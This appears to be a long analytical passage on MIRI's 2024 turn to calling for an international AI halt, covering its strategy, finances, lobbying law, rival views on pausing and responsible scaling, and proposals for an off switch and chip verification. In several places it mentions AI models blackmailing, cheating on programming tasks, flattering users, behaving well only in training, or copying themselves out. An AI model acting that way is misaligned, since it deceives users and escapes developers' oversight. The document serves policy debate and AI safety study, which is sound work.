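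The employee did not want to lead with the first of these. If politicians hear that bad people may use superintelligence to get what they want, the employee expected, they will conclude that good people could use it too and that their own country should build it first. The employee also thought it very unlikely that anyone could control the first superintelligent systems, so the message would be false as well as harmful. This argument is good if MIRI is right about control, but it also makes it hard for MIRI to change its message if people come to believe that alignment is going well, which was Wei Dai's worry.

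The reader who had been calling MIRI overconfident since 2011 pointed out that a mistake in a large campaign could discredit everyone who had called for a pause. Nobody in the discussion answered this point. MIRI can choose to risk its own reputation, but it cannot get consent from every group the public associates with it.

A reader who put the chance of extinction below 20 per cent commented on the forum copy of MIRI's May strategy, questioning whether MIRI's confidence was justified. He thought its case relied on analogies and was too informal to answer precisely. In his summary, someone builds an AI that acts as a single agent with long-term goals, it rapidly improves itself until it can do almost anything, its goals turn out to be unrelated to what its makers tried to teach it, and it kills everyone. He argued that a theory able to support such strong conclusions should also predict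 something surprising that people could check before any extinction, and he did not think MIRI had made such a prediction in twenty years.

A reader replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 even though they cannot predict the weather two months ahead. Another responded that anyone with a good model of the climate in 2100 can also say something about 2040 and 2070, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be on the way. But there are exceptions, since Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that flight was possible without knowing what the first aeroplane would look like.

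The example of flight supports MIRI's claim that machines can surpass people, since human brains already show that intelligence is possible. It gives much less support to the claim that such machines would kill everyone, because whether they would depends on how developers build and train them. The demand for earlier predictions is therefore fair for this second claim, which is MIRI's main reason for a shutdown. One critic also listed Yudkowsky's past mistakes, saying he had expected a small group to write the first AGI, dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power.

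The reader who started this argument expected AI to be very good for people alive today, so he saw a shutdown as a great loss.

### The end of Agent Foundations at MIRI

MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team but had grown increasingly doubtful that its work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it continue as an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own money, as the research group AI Impacts did. They decided on a separation instead, and praised the team's work.

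Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) described the same events more bluntly that August, saying that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for just over a month. The process leading to the decision, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

One reader asked why an organization that wanted a halt would stop supporting the research people could do during it. He argued that even if the plan was to wait for more intelligent successors, they would benefit from having as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The employee was glad that this line of work existed, but said the leadership did not have enough hope in it to keep funding it.

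Another critic said that MIRI should maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. By that measure, ten extra years are worth nothing if nobody learns anything useful in them, and doubling the rate of progress is worth as much as doubling the delay. The formula leaves out any benefit of living longer before a catastrophe, but it expresses the objection well, since MIRI was putting almost all its effort into the delay.

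The separation may not have reduced research much. A reader who had drafted an open letter against it changed his mind after talking to the team. He decided that they would do better in their own organization, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work. He was trying to help them set one up and thought it would probably work out for most of them, though they had not agreed on a leader or a common plan. Another reader thought the team might also find it easier to get money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

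This was a large break for MIRI. In January Bourgon had expected to continue the alignment programmes, but six months later MIRI no longer had the team that carried on its best-known research.

### Spending and savings

In its year-end update, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, close to its low of 2022. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), which outside accountants audited, give a higher total of $6.48 million, although the projection may not have counted exactly the same things. They also show how the spending changed:

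| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $5.10 million | $3.25 million |
| Outreach | $0.95 million | $1.76 million |
| Management and general | $0.87 million | $1.45 million |
| Fundraising | $0.16 million | $0.02 million |
| Total | $7.08 million | $6.48 million |

MIRI's spending on outreach rose by 85 per cent, and its spending on research fell by 36 per cent. It still spent nearly twice as much on research as on outreach, but the research figure includes the governance team, so these accounts do not show how much went to alignment. MIRI spent only $250 on advertising in the whole year.

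Duleba had said in May that MIRI would hold its first fundraiser in five years. MIRI cancelled it because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Its expenses had been lower than it had expected earlier in the year, and its investments had done well.

MIRI received only about $600,000 in grants and contributions in 2024, less than a tenth of what it spent. It paid for the new strategy mostly from savings that donors had given before the turn. MIRI did not know how many funders of its alignment research would support a political campaign, and it said it would have to scale back drastically if too few did. Its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the end of 2023 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024 and $12.4 million at the end of 2025, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

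### How much a charity may lobby

MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a kind of American charity. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that such charities may not take part in political campaigns. Duleba could ask readers to vote with the danger of AI in mind, but she could not tell them which candidate to support.

The older rule on lobbying says only that it must not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, which leaves a good deal open to interpretation. A charity can instead file a short form and accept a fixed spending limit. The US tax agency sets out the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The charity may spend the following on lobbying each year:

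- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes;
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000;
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000;
- 5 per cent of anything above that, until the total allowance reaches $1 million.

Nearly everything a charity spends counts towards the calculation. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* lists the exceptions as investment management, unrelated businesses and some fundraising costs.

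With a budget of $5.6 million, the charity may spend up to $430,000 on lobbying. This is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of the budget plus 5% of the remaining $4.1 million ($205,000). No more than a quarter of the limit, or $107,500, may go to grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). Grassroots lobbying tries to influence public opinion about legislation, while direct lobbying addresses the legislators. If the charity spent $530,000, it would owe a tax of $25,000, a quarter of the excess. It could also lose its tax exemption if it lobbied too much over four years.

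MIRI chose the spending limit for its lobbying and stayed far below it. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows $56,933 of direct lobbying in 2024, against a limit of $475,435 based on its spending, and no grassroots lobbying. In 2023 it spent $232,701 against a limit of $427,858. MIRI spent much less on what the law defines as lobbying in the year after it made policy its first priority.

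The limit on lobbying applies only to attempts to influence legislation. Yudkowsky is not lobbying when he tells a television audience that superintelligence would kill everyone, because he is not asking anyone to pass a particular bill. Advice to a government department about how it buys AI does not count either. MIRI could therefore run a large public campaign while doing almost no lobbying in the legal sense.

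Bourgon was right that the law limited MIRI, but the limit was not what held it back in 2024. The limit would matter more if Congress took up a bill to halt AI development. A $430,000 allowance is about a tenth of what MIRI paid in salaries that year and would pay for only a small lobbying team.

### Plan and output

A forum user called Roko asked what MIRI was doing. He pointed out that it had about $20 million and a great deal of influence, while its website listed a workshop from 2018 and papers from several years earlier. He said the question was not hostile. A member of the communications team answered that most of the work was going into rock content that MIRI had not yet announced. The employee explained that 2024 "looked quieter, from the outside" than 2023 in large part because MIRI was changing from one kind of organization to another.

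Two readers who disagreed about nearly everything else in the discussion of the June newsletter agreed that MIRI produced little for its size and budget. One thought MIRI was working on the problem by hiring, but expected to be fairly disappointed if its output had not grown within three to six months.

The communications team did grow. In January it consisted of Duleba, who had joined full-time the previous September, and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work alone since 2014. Stewart joined in February, and the writers Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe joined in April. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Stewart then revived the newsletter and helped run the press office. Staff also attended six conferences, helped the governance team finish its papers, and commented on drafts by allied groups. Bensinger publicly answered Leopold Aschenbrenner,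 a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race to build superintelligence. Bensinger proposed an American-led alliance to halt the work instead.

The team missed its main deadline, launching the new website in early 2025 instead of 2024. Trouble with web developers and changes of strategy contributed to the delay, but Howe thought the writing was the biggest difficulty. MIRI was used to writing precisely for technical readers, and now it had to explain upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to people who knew little about the subject. Many of the attempts failed. The book and the online reference were still in preparation at the end of 2024.

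Howe also described a disagreement inside MIRI that surprised him. The staff agreed that AI was dangerous and that the world needed a halt, but had quite different ideas about how audiences think and what would persuade them. Senior staff knew from long experience how clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary people. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. She interviewed people with varying knowledge of AI to test MIRI's assumptions, and Rogero tried services that measure how people respond to a message.

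Knowing more about its audiences would have helped MIRI decide how to speak to them. In May, Duleba had presented bluntness as MIRI's carefully considered choice. The staff evidently agreed on being honest, but not on which arguments to put first or how to explain them.

MIRI also remained dependent on Yudkowsky. All three media appearances that Howe highlighted, including one on *PBS News Hour*, were his. Howe wrote that MIRI still wanted more spokespeople but found the role especially hard to fill. Late in the year, Duleba gave up managing the communications team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

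Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since three of the team's five members had only just joined. But interview requests fell somewhat in 2024, after MIRI had received more than it could accept in 2023. Because MIRI put lasting material first, it spent part of a period of unusual public interest on work it had not yet published. Howe wrote that some staff were disappointed by how little they had published, and that in 2025 they would probably err the other way, publishing promptly even when not fully satisfied with the wording.

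## 2023–2024: how other safety organizations responded

The most open debate among AI safety researchers about stopping AI took place in September and October 2023, before MIRI published its new strategy. The researchers were responding to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the open letter of March 2023, and the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Few organizations took an official position, and most statements came from individuals, many of whom stressed that they spoke only for themselves.

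### Campaigners for a halt

The protest movement PauseAI made a demand close to MIRI's. PauseAI (2023) announced a demonstration at Bletchley Park on 1 November and urged the politicians there to ban the creation of superintelligent AI immediately. It accepted that AI could make their countries richer but asked them to put safety first. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported international PauseAI protests on 21 October and ran a few billboards in London asking for a pause on scaling, the training of ever more powerful models.

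Control AI started that October to campaign against responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as a developer's statement of how capable a model it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and of when it would stop scaling or releasing models until those safeguards improve. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities and had been advising on these policies. According to Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the policies looked cautious but let companies scale without limits. The group takes credit for the summit's communiqué not endorsing the policies and for the prime minister's refusal to use the term, but it offers no evidence that its campaign caused either.

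Control AI also published a British poll with YouGov, in which 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a poll, but the answers suggest that most of them did not find the idea absurd.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023), two leaders of the AI company Conjecture, angrily accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real opinion. "In a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped," they wrote, and they put the chance of everyone dying if it continued at more than 10 per cent. They complained that support for responsible scaling made their work harder, because people kept telling them that most of the field thought there was an acceptable way to continue. They said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's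 chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The clearest public calls for a stop they could name came from Yudkowsky and Soares.

Conjecture and Control AI were linked through Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and directed Control AI's campaign. In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote that a truck for the campaign had circled Parliament Square showing a video in which his colleague Paul Christiano gave a 50 per cent overall chance of doom. The back of the truck carried a slogan that responsible scaling meant no checks, limits or control. Neyman took this as an attack on Christiano, but another reader thought the campaign was using him as a credible source. Control AI's website had been anonymous until that month, when it named Miotti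 as the campaign's director.

A reader told Leahy and Alfour that they had misjudged who was helping them, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had made campaigners easier to believe by publicly acknowledging that AI might kill everyone. The reader argued that if Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field, their leaders would have dismissed the idea as science fiction. Another reader replied that AI scientists would have become just as worried once they saw what the systems could do. Neither claim about what would have happened can be tested, but the first reader had a point about tactics, since campaigners regularly quoted the three lab heads.

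On the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers welcomed MIRI's January 2024 strategy. One had long hoped for it, reasoning that if nobody can speed up alignment, people have to slow down the rest of AI research. Another wanted to wait at least a century, and probably forever, before building superintelligence. MIRI also wants a halt, but it considers never building superintelligence a tragedy.

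### Karnofsky, Christiano and Soares on responsible scaling

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. When people asked whether he favoured a pause, he answered in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, "the world would pause now". He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they do now.

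He described a pause similar to MIRI's. It would cover general improvements in AI, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research on better algorithms. It would end only when developers could take another step with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought that pausing, or alternating pauses with small steps, might be right for decades.

However, he was not sure that asking for this would achieve it. Governments might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips, so that progress would be faster than ever once the ban ended or somebody evaded it. Rules that relied on honesty might drive cautious people out of the field and leave it to less cautious ones. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training runs larger than current ones, even without an international agreement, because it would show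 other countries how serious the danger was. He would have opposed a badly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. He said he had little confidence in either judgement.

Karnofsky thought responsible scaling could attract a much larger coalition, because even someone who considers the danger remote can agree that a company should stop if its tests show a model is dangerous. People could settle on one such condition and add stricter ones later. He acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, and said that regulation stricter than anything companies impose on themselves would also be necessary.

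He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader, who agreed with nearly everything he said about the danger, wondered whether these ties explained his preference for company policies over an immediate pause. They might have, but his worry about partly enforced bans deserves an answer regardless of his financial interests.

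Christiano took a similar view. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware "would reduce risk further" than even very good company policies. But he thought it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option. He thought very good responsible scaling policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and developers to respond by managing the danger or stopping. He conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a company responsible if it imposed a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

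Christiano considered Anthropic's policy a good start. It specified test results that would oblige the company to adopt stronger safeguards, and he was well over 90 per cent confident that those results would appear before an irreversible catastrophe. But the tests were rough, and Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, so he wanted independent oversight. One critic replied that governments would make things worse by turning such a policy into law, because the companies would have written their own rules.

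The British government asked the leading AI developers to publish their safety policies for the AI Safety Summit. Just before the summit, Soares assessed them in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), writing, "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." He ranked Anthropic's policy first, closely followed by OpenAI's, and Meta's last, but would have given every company an F.

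Even so, he thought it good that companies had begun to write down when they would pause. His main objection was that they would keep scaling by default unless test results required them to stop. He wanted them to stay where they were unless they could show that they needed to go further. He also asked what would happen if the leading companies stopped and smaller groups were not far behind, and he thought governments should plan for that in advance.

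Soares wanted governments to limit computing power, monitor chips and halt the development of better ones. He also wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, since every company would claim to be careful enough. He thought a company should, in principle, pay something like an insurance premium to the people it put at risk.

Christiano and Soares disagreed mainly about what would happen as AI systems approached dangerous capabilities. A responsible scaling policy can do much of what a halt would do if tests reliably give warning and the companies then stop, but it does very little if the tests miss something or a competitor carries on. METR shared some of this doubt and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

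Supporters of a halt also disagreed about company policies such as Anthropic's. Control AI campaigned against these policies, while Soares mildly praised them as a first step.

Another argument concerned political tactics. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, noted that people who block new housing seldom say they oppose it. They ask for housing that is affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife. Few people can object to these requests, but enough such conditions can stop a project as surely as a ban. MIRI had ruled out this approach because it wanted politicians to understand exactly why they were stopping.

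### The pause debate of September 2023

In September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. *Debate series* (2023) lists participants from MIRI, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, AI Impacts and other groups, all taking part as individuals. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate, the writer Scott Alexander observed that everyone involved considered AI dangerous but that they disagreed about what a pause was and whether one was possible.

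Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported a pause on large training runs under a multilateral agreement. But the essay with the most votes and comments was Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. *AI Pause Debate*, the forum's index of the posts, lists hers at 141 points and Greg Colbourn's call for a global stop at 76. According to *AI Pause Debate 2023*, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company received 100 points for proposing conditional pauses. Readers can vote for an essay because it is interesting, so the points don't show that the forum opposed a pause.

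Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a group that researches open AI models. Her first major objection, often called the hardware overhang, concerns the chips that accumulate during a pause:

1. Governments stop large training runs but not the development of better chips, which have many other uses.
2. The computing power a given sum buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. It is 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty.
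3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once, and AI abilities jump.
4. People normally make a technology safe by using it, noticing faults and correcting them. A sudden jump leaves little time for that, so the pause has made the most dangerous kind of progress more likely.

Ending the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that politicians would manage it carefully.

One reply is to halt hardware as well, as Soares had proposed. The objection therefore applies less to MIRI's proposal than to the Future of Life Institute's March letter and to PauseAI's proposal, which Belrose said left hardware out. But a hardware halt is much harder to get. In the discussion of Leahy and Alfour's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared it to asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. A reader of Karnofsky's post doubted that the public would accept the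 lost jobs and the fall in the stock market. Another reader thought the damage might be smaller if the same companies could develop and sell chips with built-in monitoring.

A reader of Christiano's post argued instead that AI companies that train larger models also pay for more and better chips, so stopping them would slow hardware progress too. The reader added that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical example of such an overhang. These points make Belrose's figures look like an upper estimate, though other industries would still buy chips.

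The halt MIRI proposes has no planned end date, so a jump in AI capabilities when it ends is a more distant problem. Belrose also argues that a ban becomes harder to enforce every year as hardware gets cheaper and smaller. This is more serious for MIRI because the problem grows the longer the halt lasts, and MIRI may need a long one.

Belrose also expected development to move to countries with laxer rules. Each country could gain a lot of money and military power by refusing to sign a pause agreement, or by signing and cheating. Companies inside the pausing countries could secretly rent computers abroad. The researchers least concerned about safety would take jobs in other countries, possibly working remotely, and foreign governments would invest more to get ahead. The pausing countries would then have to resume development before the others overtook them, or consider attacking those countries.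 She cited Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes as an example of the temptation to attack.

The obvious answer is a worldwide agreement, which MIRI had asked for. One critic argued that a national pause could serve as a stopgap while countries negotiated, and said Belrose had attacked a straw man. Belrose replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that calling a measure a stopgap does not make it lead to a global agreement. Her point is fair, but it also applies to her own predictions. Karnofsky expected an American law to encourage other countries, Belrose expected them to take advantage of it, and neither prediction had a close precedent.

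Belrose thought some AI development would get around a weak pause, but she also opposed a global one because a world authority strong enough to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, similarly argued in the debate that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. To answer both, MIRI needed to show that governments could enforce a halt without acquiring unlimited power.

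Belrose's remaining objection was that a pause would hold back alignment research, which she thought was going well. Developers had turned unruly language models into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. She saw little left to learn from GPT-4, which she considered about as well aligned as it could be. Users could trick it into harmful answers, but she did not count that as a failure of alignment, because people can be tricked too. She also worried that officials would have to approve safety research during a pause, slowing it as drug regulators slow medicine.

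She based her optimism on what she called the white box argument. Most children grow up with roughly the values of their society, even though nobody can see or adjust every connection in their brains. Developers, by contrast, have complete access to a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts all of it. If a model were secretly planning murder, she argued, the plan would not improve its answers, so training would almost certainly weaken the plan.

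Readers objected that access is not the same as understanding. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only during training may get identical scores, and researchers had no reliable way to tell them apart. One reader proposed building a model that betrays people in a game, retraining it on something else, and measuring how long the tendency to betray lasted. This experiment could settle part of the argument without a larger model.

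Karnofsky also thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing systems. A pause would keep them from studying abilities that no model yet had. How much this matters depends on whether the next model would mainly be a better research subject or would itself be dangerous.

### Testable predictions

In a May 2024 comment on MIRI's communications strategy, Barnett also complained that MIRI had predicted nothing surprising that people could check before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had already argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this defence a cop-out, because forecasters usually do better with the near future than with the distant one.

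Besides the comparison with climate, one defender argued that ChatGPT's good behaviour is evidence against a prediction about superintelligence only if ChatGPT is a good guide to how superintelligence will work. MIRI's supporters can therefore doubt that lessons from today's systems will carry over.

The reader who had answered the climate comparison gave more examples of forecasts that also predict earlier or smaller effects. People who foresaw that Covid would infect millions within five months also had some idea of the numbers at two months, even if they knew nothing about vaccines. Someone who can explain how a nuclear war would kill billions can also explain how one bomb would kill many people. By the same reasoning, if training gives AI systems goals their makers did not intend, weaker systems should show some sign of it.

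After Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book in 2025, Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). He and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They had an obvious interest in the answer, but they examined the evidence more closely than Barnett had in his comment.

By then, Yudkowsky and Soares did point to existing systems. The book's online appendix lists cases of Claude Opus 4 using blackmail, another Claude model cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT flattering users excessively. It presents them as signs that AI systems have alien drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating and flattery are recognizably human, and that such behaviour was rare in the models people used every day.

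Barnett and colleagues also rejected the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's brain only through its genes, which hold far less information than the brain does and none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so they considered it more like a child's learning. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

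Finally, they doubted that humanity would have only one chance to get alignment right. They gave the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off but cannot take over the world. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, they argued, developers can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

One reader replied that AI systems do not need alien goals to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish goals might be disastrous. Another thought the worst behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable, and complained that when researchers produce an early example, critics dismiss it as artificial.

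Barnett and colleagues made two criticisms that are hard to reconcile. They wrote that the theory predicts nothing before superintelligence, but also that it would most naturally lead people to expect today's systems to plot murder, which they rarely do. If the theory does predict this, people can test it before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compared discounting this behaviour to suspecting a co-worker who brings in biscuits of trying to poison the office. But the co-worker, unlike the models, has not been trained through millions of corrections to look generous.

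The reply about training is reasonable, but it again makes the theory hard to test, because good behaviour is then weak evidence about a system's goals. That is a good reason to doubt MIRI's near certainty, but a weaker reason to oppose a pause. Barnett himself put the chance of extinction below 20 per cent, and Karnofsky wanted a worldwide pause while committing only to a figure above 10 per cent.

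### What organizations said, and what their staff believed

In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour claimed that people in AI safety thought a stop to AI progress would be best but impossible, asked for something smaller, and kept quiet about their real preference so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every statement was true, and challenged people to say publicly that AI progress should stop. Duleba repeated the accusation in 2024, when she wrote that many people at more diplomatic organizations privately agreed with MIRI.

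The organizations' official positions gave outsiders little to check this against:

- **Open Philanthropy** does not appear to have taken an official position on a halt. Karnofsky said that his views were not the organization's. A reader of his post was surprised at how quiet it had been since GPT-4 and wanted it to speak through its grants.
- **The Center for AI Safety** had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, it described the companies' safety policies and how they differed, without calling for a halt.
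- **The Future of Life Institute** had asked only for the six-month pause in its March letter.
- **Redwood Research** does not appear to have published an official answer to MIRI either. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, agreed to join the September debate only as an individual.
- **Anthropic** had its responsible scaling policy, under which it would keep developing more capable models and pause if it could not meet the required safeguards.

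Some people accepted the challenge. One reader of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* said on the record that, given a magic button "that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years", they would press it. Christiano published his post on responsible scaling the same day as Leahy and Alfour's, although he had written it the week before because several people had asked for his views. He denied the accusation: "I don’t think I’ve ever hidden my views about the dangers of AI". Karnofsky also published his own statement that month. All three show that some people who were not campaigning for a stop would have liked one, but they are poor examples of people hiding their beliefs because they had now stated them openly.

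Better evidence came from a commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. The commenter thought that many of them worried most about AI taking over but talked to officials about biological weapons, a danger they also believed was real, because it sounded more plausible. Some also discouraged inexperienced newcomers from meeting congressional staff, in case a clumsy meeting discredited a good proposal. The commenter had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing after speaking openly about superintelligence. These impressions came from a limited number of conversations, but the pressure to sound moderate is believable.

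Another reader of the post gave a public example from a Senate hearing, where the committee's chair asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, how great a risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered that he did not know, then recommended outside testing and controls on computing power. The reader believed that this understated Matheny's actual concern, but was relying on a personal impression of his views, and Matheny may have been answering honestly.

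These examples concern how frightened people were, whereas Duleba claimed that they agreed with MIRI. Greenblatt thought Leahy and Alfour had confused fear with agreement. He believed many of the people they criticized expected measures other than a pause to bring the risk below 10 per cent. He roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35 per cent, but thought that good safety standards, required by a regulator, could reduce it to less than 5 per cent. If he ran the United States, he would probably slow scaling considerably but concentrate on standards, because he expected little international cooperation.

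Someone can also publicly support a second-best policy without deceiving anyone. One reader of Leahy and Alfour's post gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is dishonest only if the person denies wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams even believed that progress should stop, and feared that Leahy and Alfour would treat ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the original post, rejected the defence that leaving something out is not lying, but that does not help establish what the silent people believed.

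A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* agreed that people should be open about the chance of catastrophe but did not want them all to call for a pause. The commenter thought that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was dangerous, but that pressing them to endorse ending economic growth had hurt it. Halving consumption by magic might solve the problem, but no government can do it that way. Someone with this view could be willing to stop AI development by magic and tell a senator that AI may kill everyone, but still vote against MIRI's treaty.

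## 2024–2026: how an international halt would work

In his 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, but he did not explain in any detail how rival governments would check on each other or when the moratorium could end. MIRI's Technical Governance Team began working on such questions in 2024. Its fullest answer is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft of fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

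### What an off switch needs

The team's immediate request to governments is still the off switch, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine in detail. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a pause.) A government that suddenly took fright at a new AI system would need several things in place already:

- **Knowledge of where the AI chips are.** Officials cannot switch off a data centre they have never heard of. Chips in military facilities, or mixed in with ordinary computers, would be especially hard for foreigners to count.
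- **A way to see what the chips are doing.** The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Officials who could not tell the difference would have to switch off both.
- **Legal powers.** Barnett and Scher ask whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what law. They leave the question open.
- **A procedure for deciding.** Somebody needs the authority to press the switch and a chain of command to carry out the order. False alarms would be expensive, but an order that came too late might be useless.

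Barnett and Scher want the switch to have several levels. A low level might stop one kind of activity for a few months, while the highest would stop all frontier development for decades. They suggest the simplest version might cover only the United States. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers, officials would first deal with the immediate danger, then pause development for months or years while preparing a longer moratorium.

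In May 2025 the off switch was still mostly a research topic. Barnett and Scher listed about 400 research questions on the switch and its alternatives. They thought the biggest difficulty was persuading the people who would have to build it. They also asked how to keep anyone from using it to seize power, and how to protect it from hackers or a misaligned AI trying to shut down other systems.

Incrementalists can support nearly all of this, so support for the switch is poor evidence that anyone has joined a shutdown camp.

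### How rivals could check on each other

Most of the off switch depends on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (August 2024) covered ways to detect unauthorized AI development and left the detection of unauthorized use for later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a promise. They assumed that both governments badly wanted an agreement and that any cheater would have the resources of a state.

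Inspectors would start by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and one training run might be split across several small ones.

The simple way to track chips is to send inspectors to count them and put up cameras. Governments could begin at once, but this works only at sites inspectors can enter, and it cannot reveal undeclared chips. A more advanced method would have each chip report its own location. Servers around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies, which limits how far it can be from each server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

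Inspectors would then have to check that the declared chips were not training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart discuss several methods:

- **Accounting for the work.** The data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat some of the work to see whether the record is true. If too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a large training run, the centre has probably complied. But the repeated work has to run on computers that both countries trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".
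- **Reading outside signs.** Training and ordinary use may draw power in different patterns. A state that expects this check can disguise the pattern, so they have little confidence in it.
- **Limiting connections.** Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could therefore connect 128 chips closely to one another but leave them only a thin link to everything else. This needs physical access but no look at the company's code. It would fail if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication.
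- **Guard processors.** A secure processor beside each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.
- **Interviews and whistleblowers.** These can uncover almost any kind of breach and have strong precedents, but they depend on somebody being willing to talk.

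Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon, although most of the verification technology would take years to develop. Until then, giving inspectors more access could make up for the missing technology. This is technically reasonable, but it makes the politics harder, because a government would have to let its main rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

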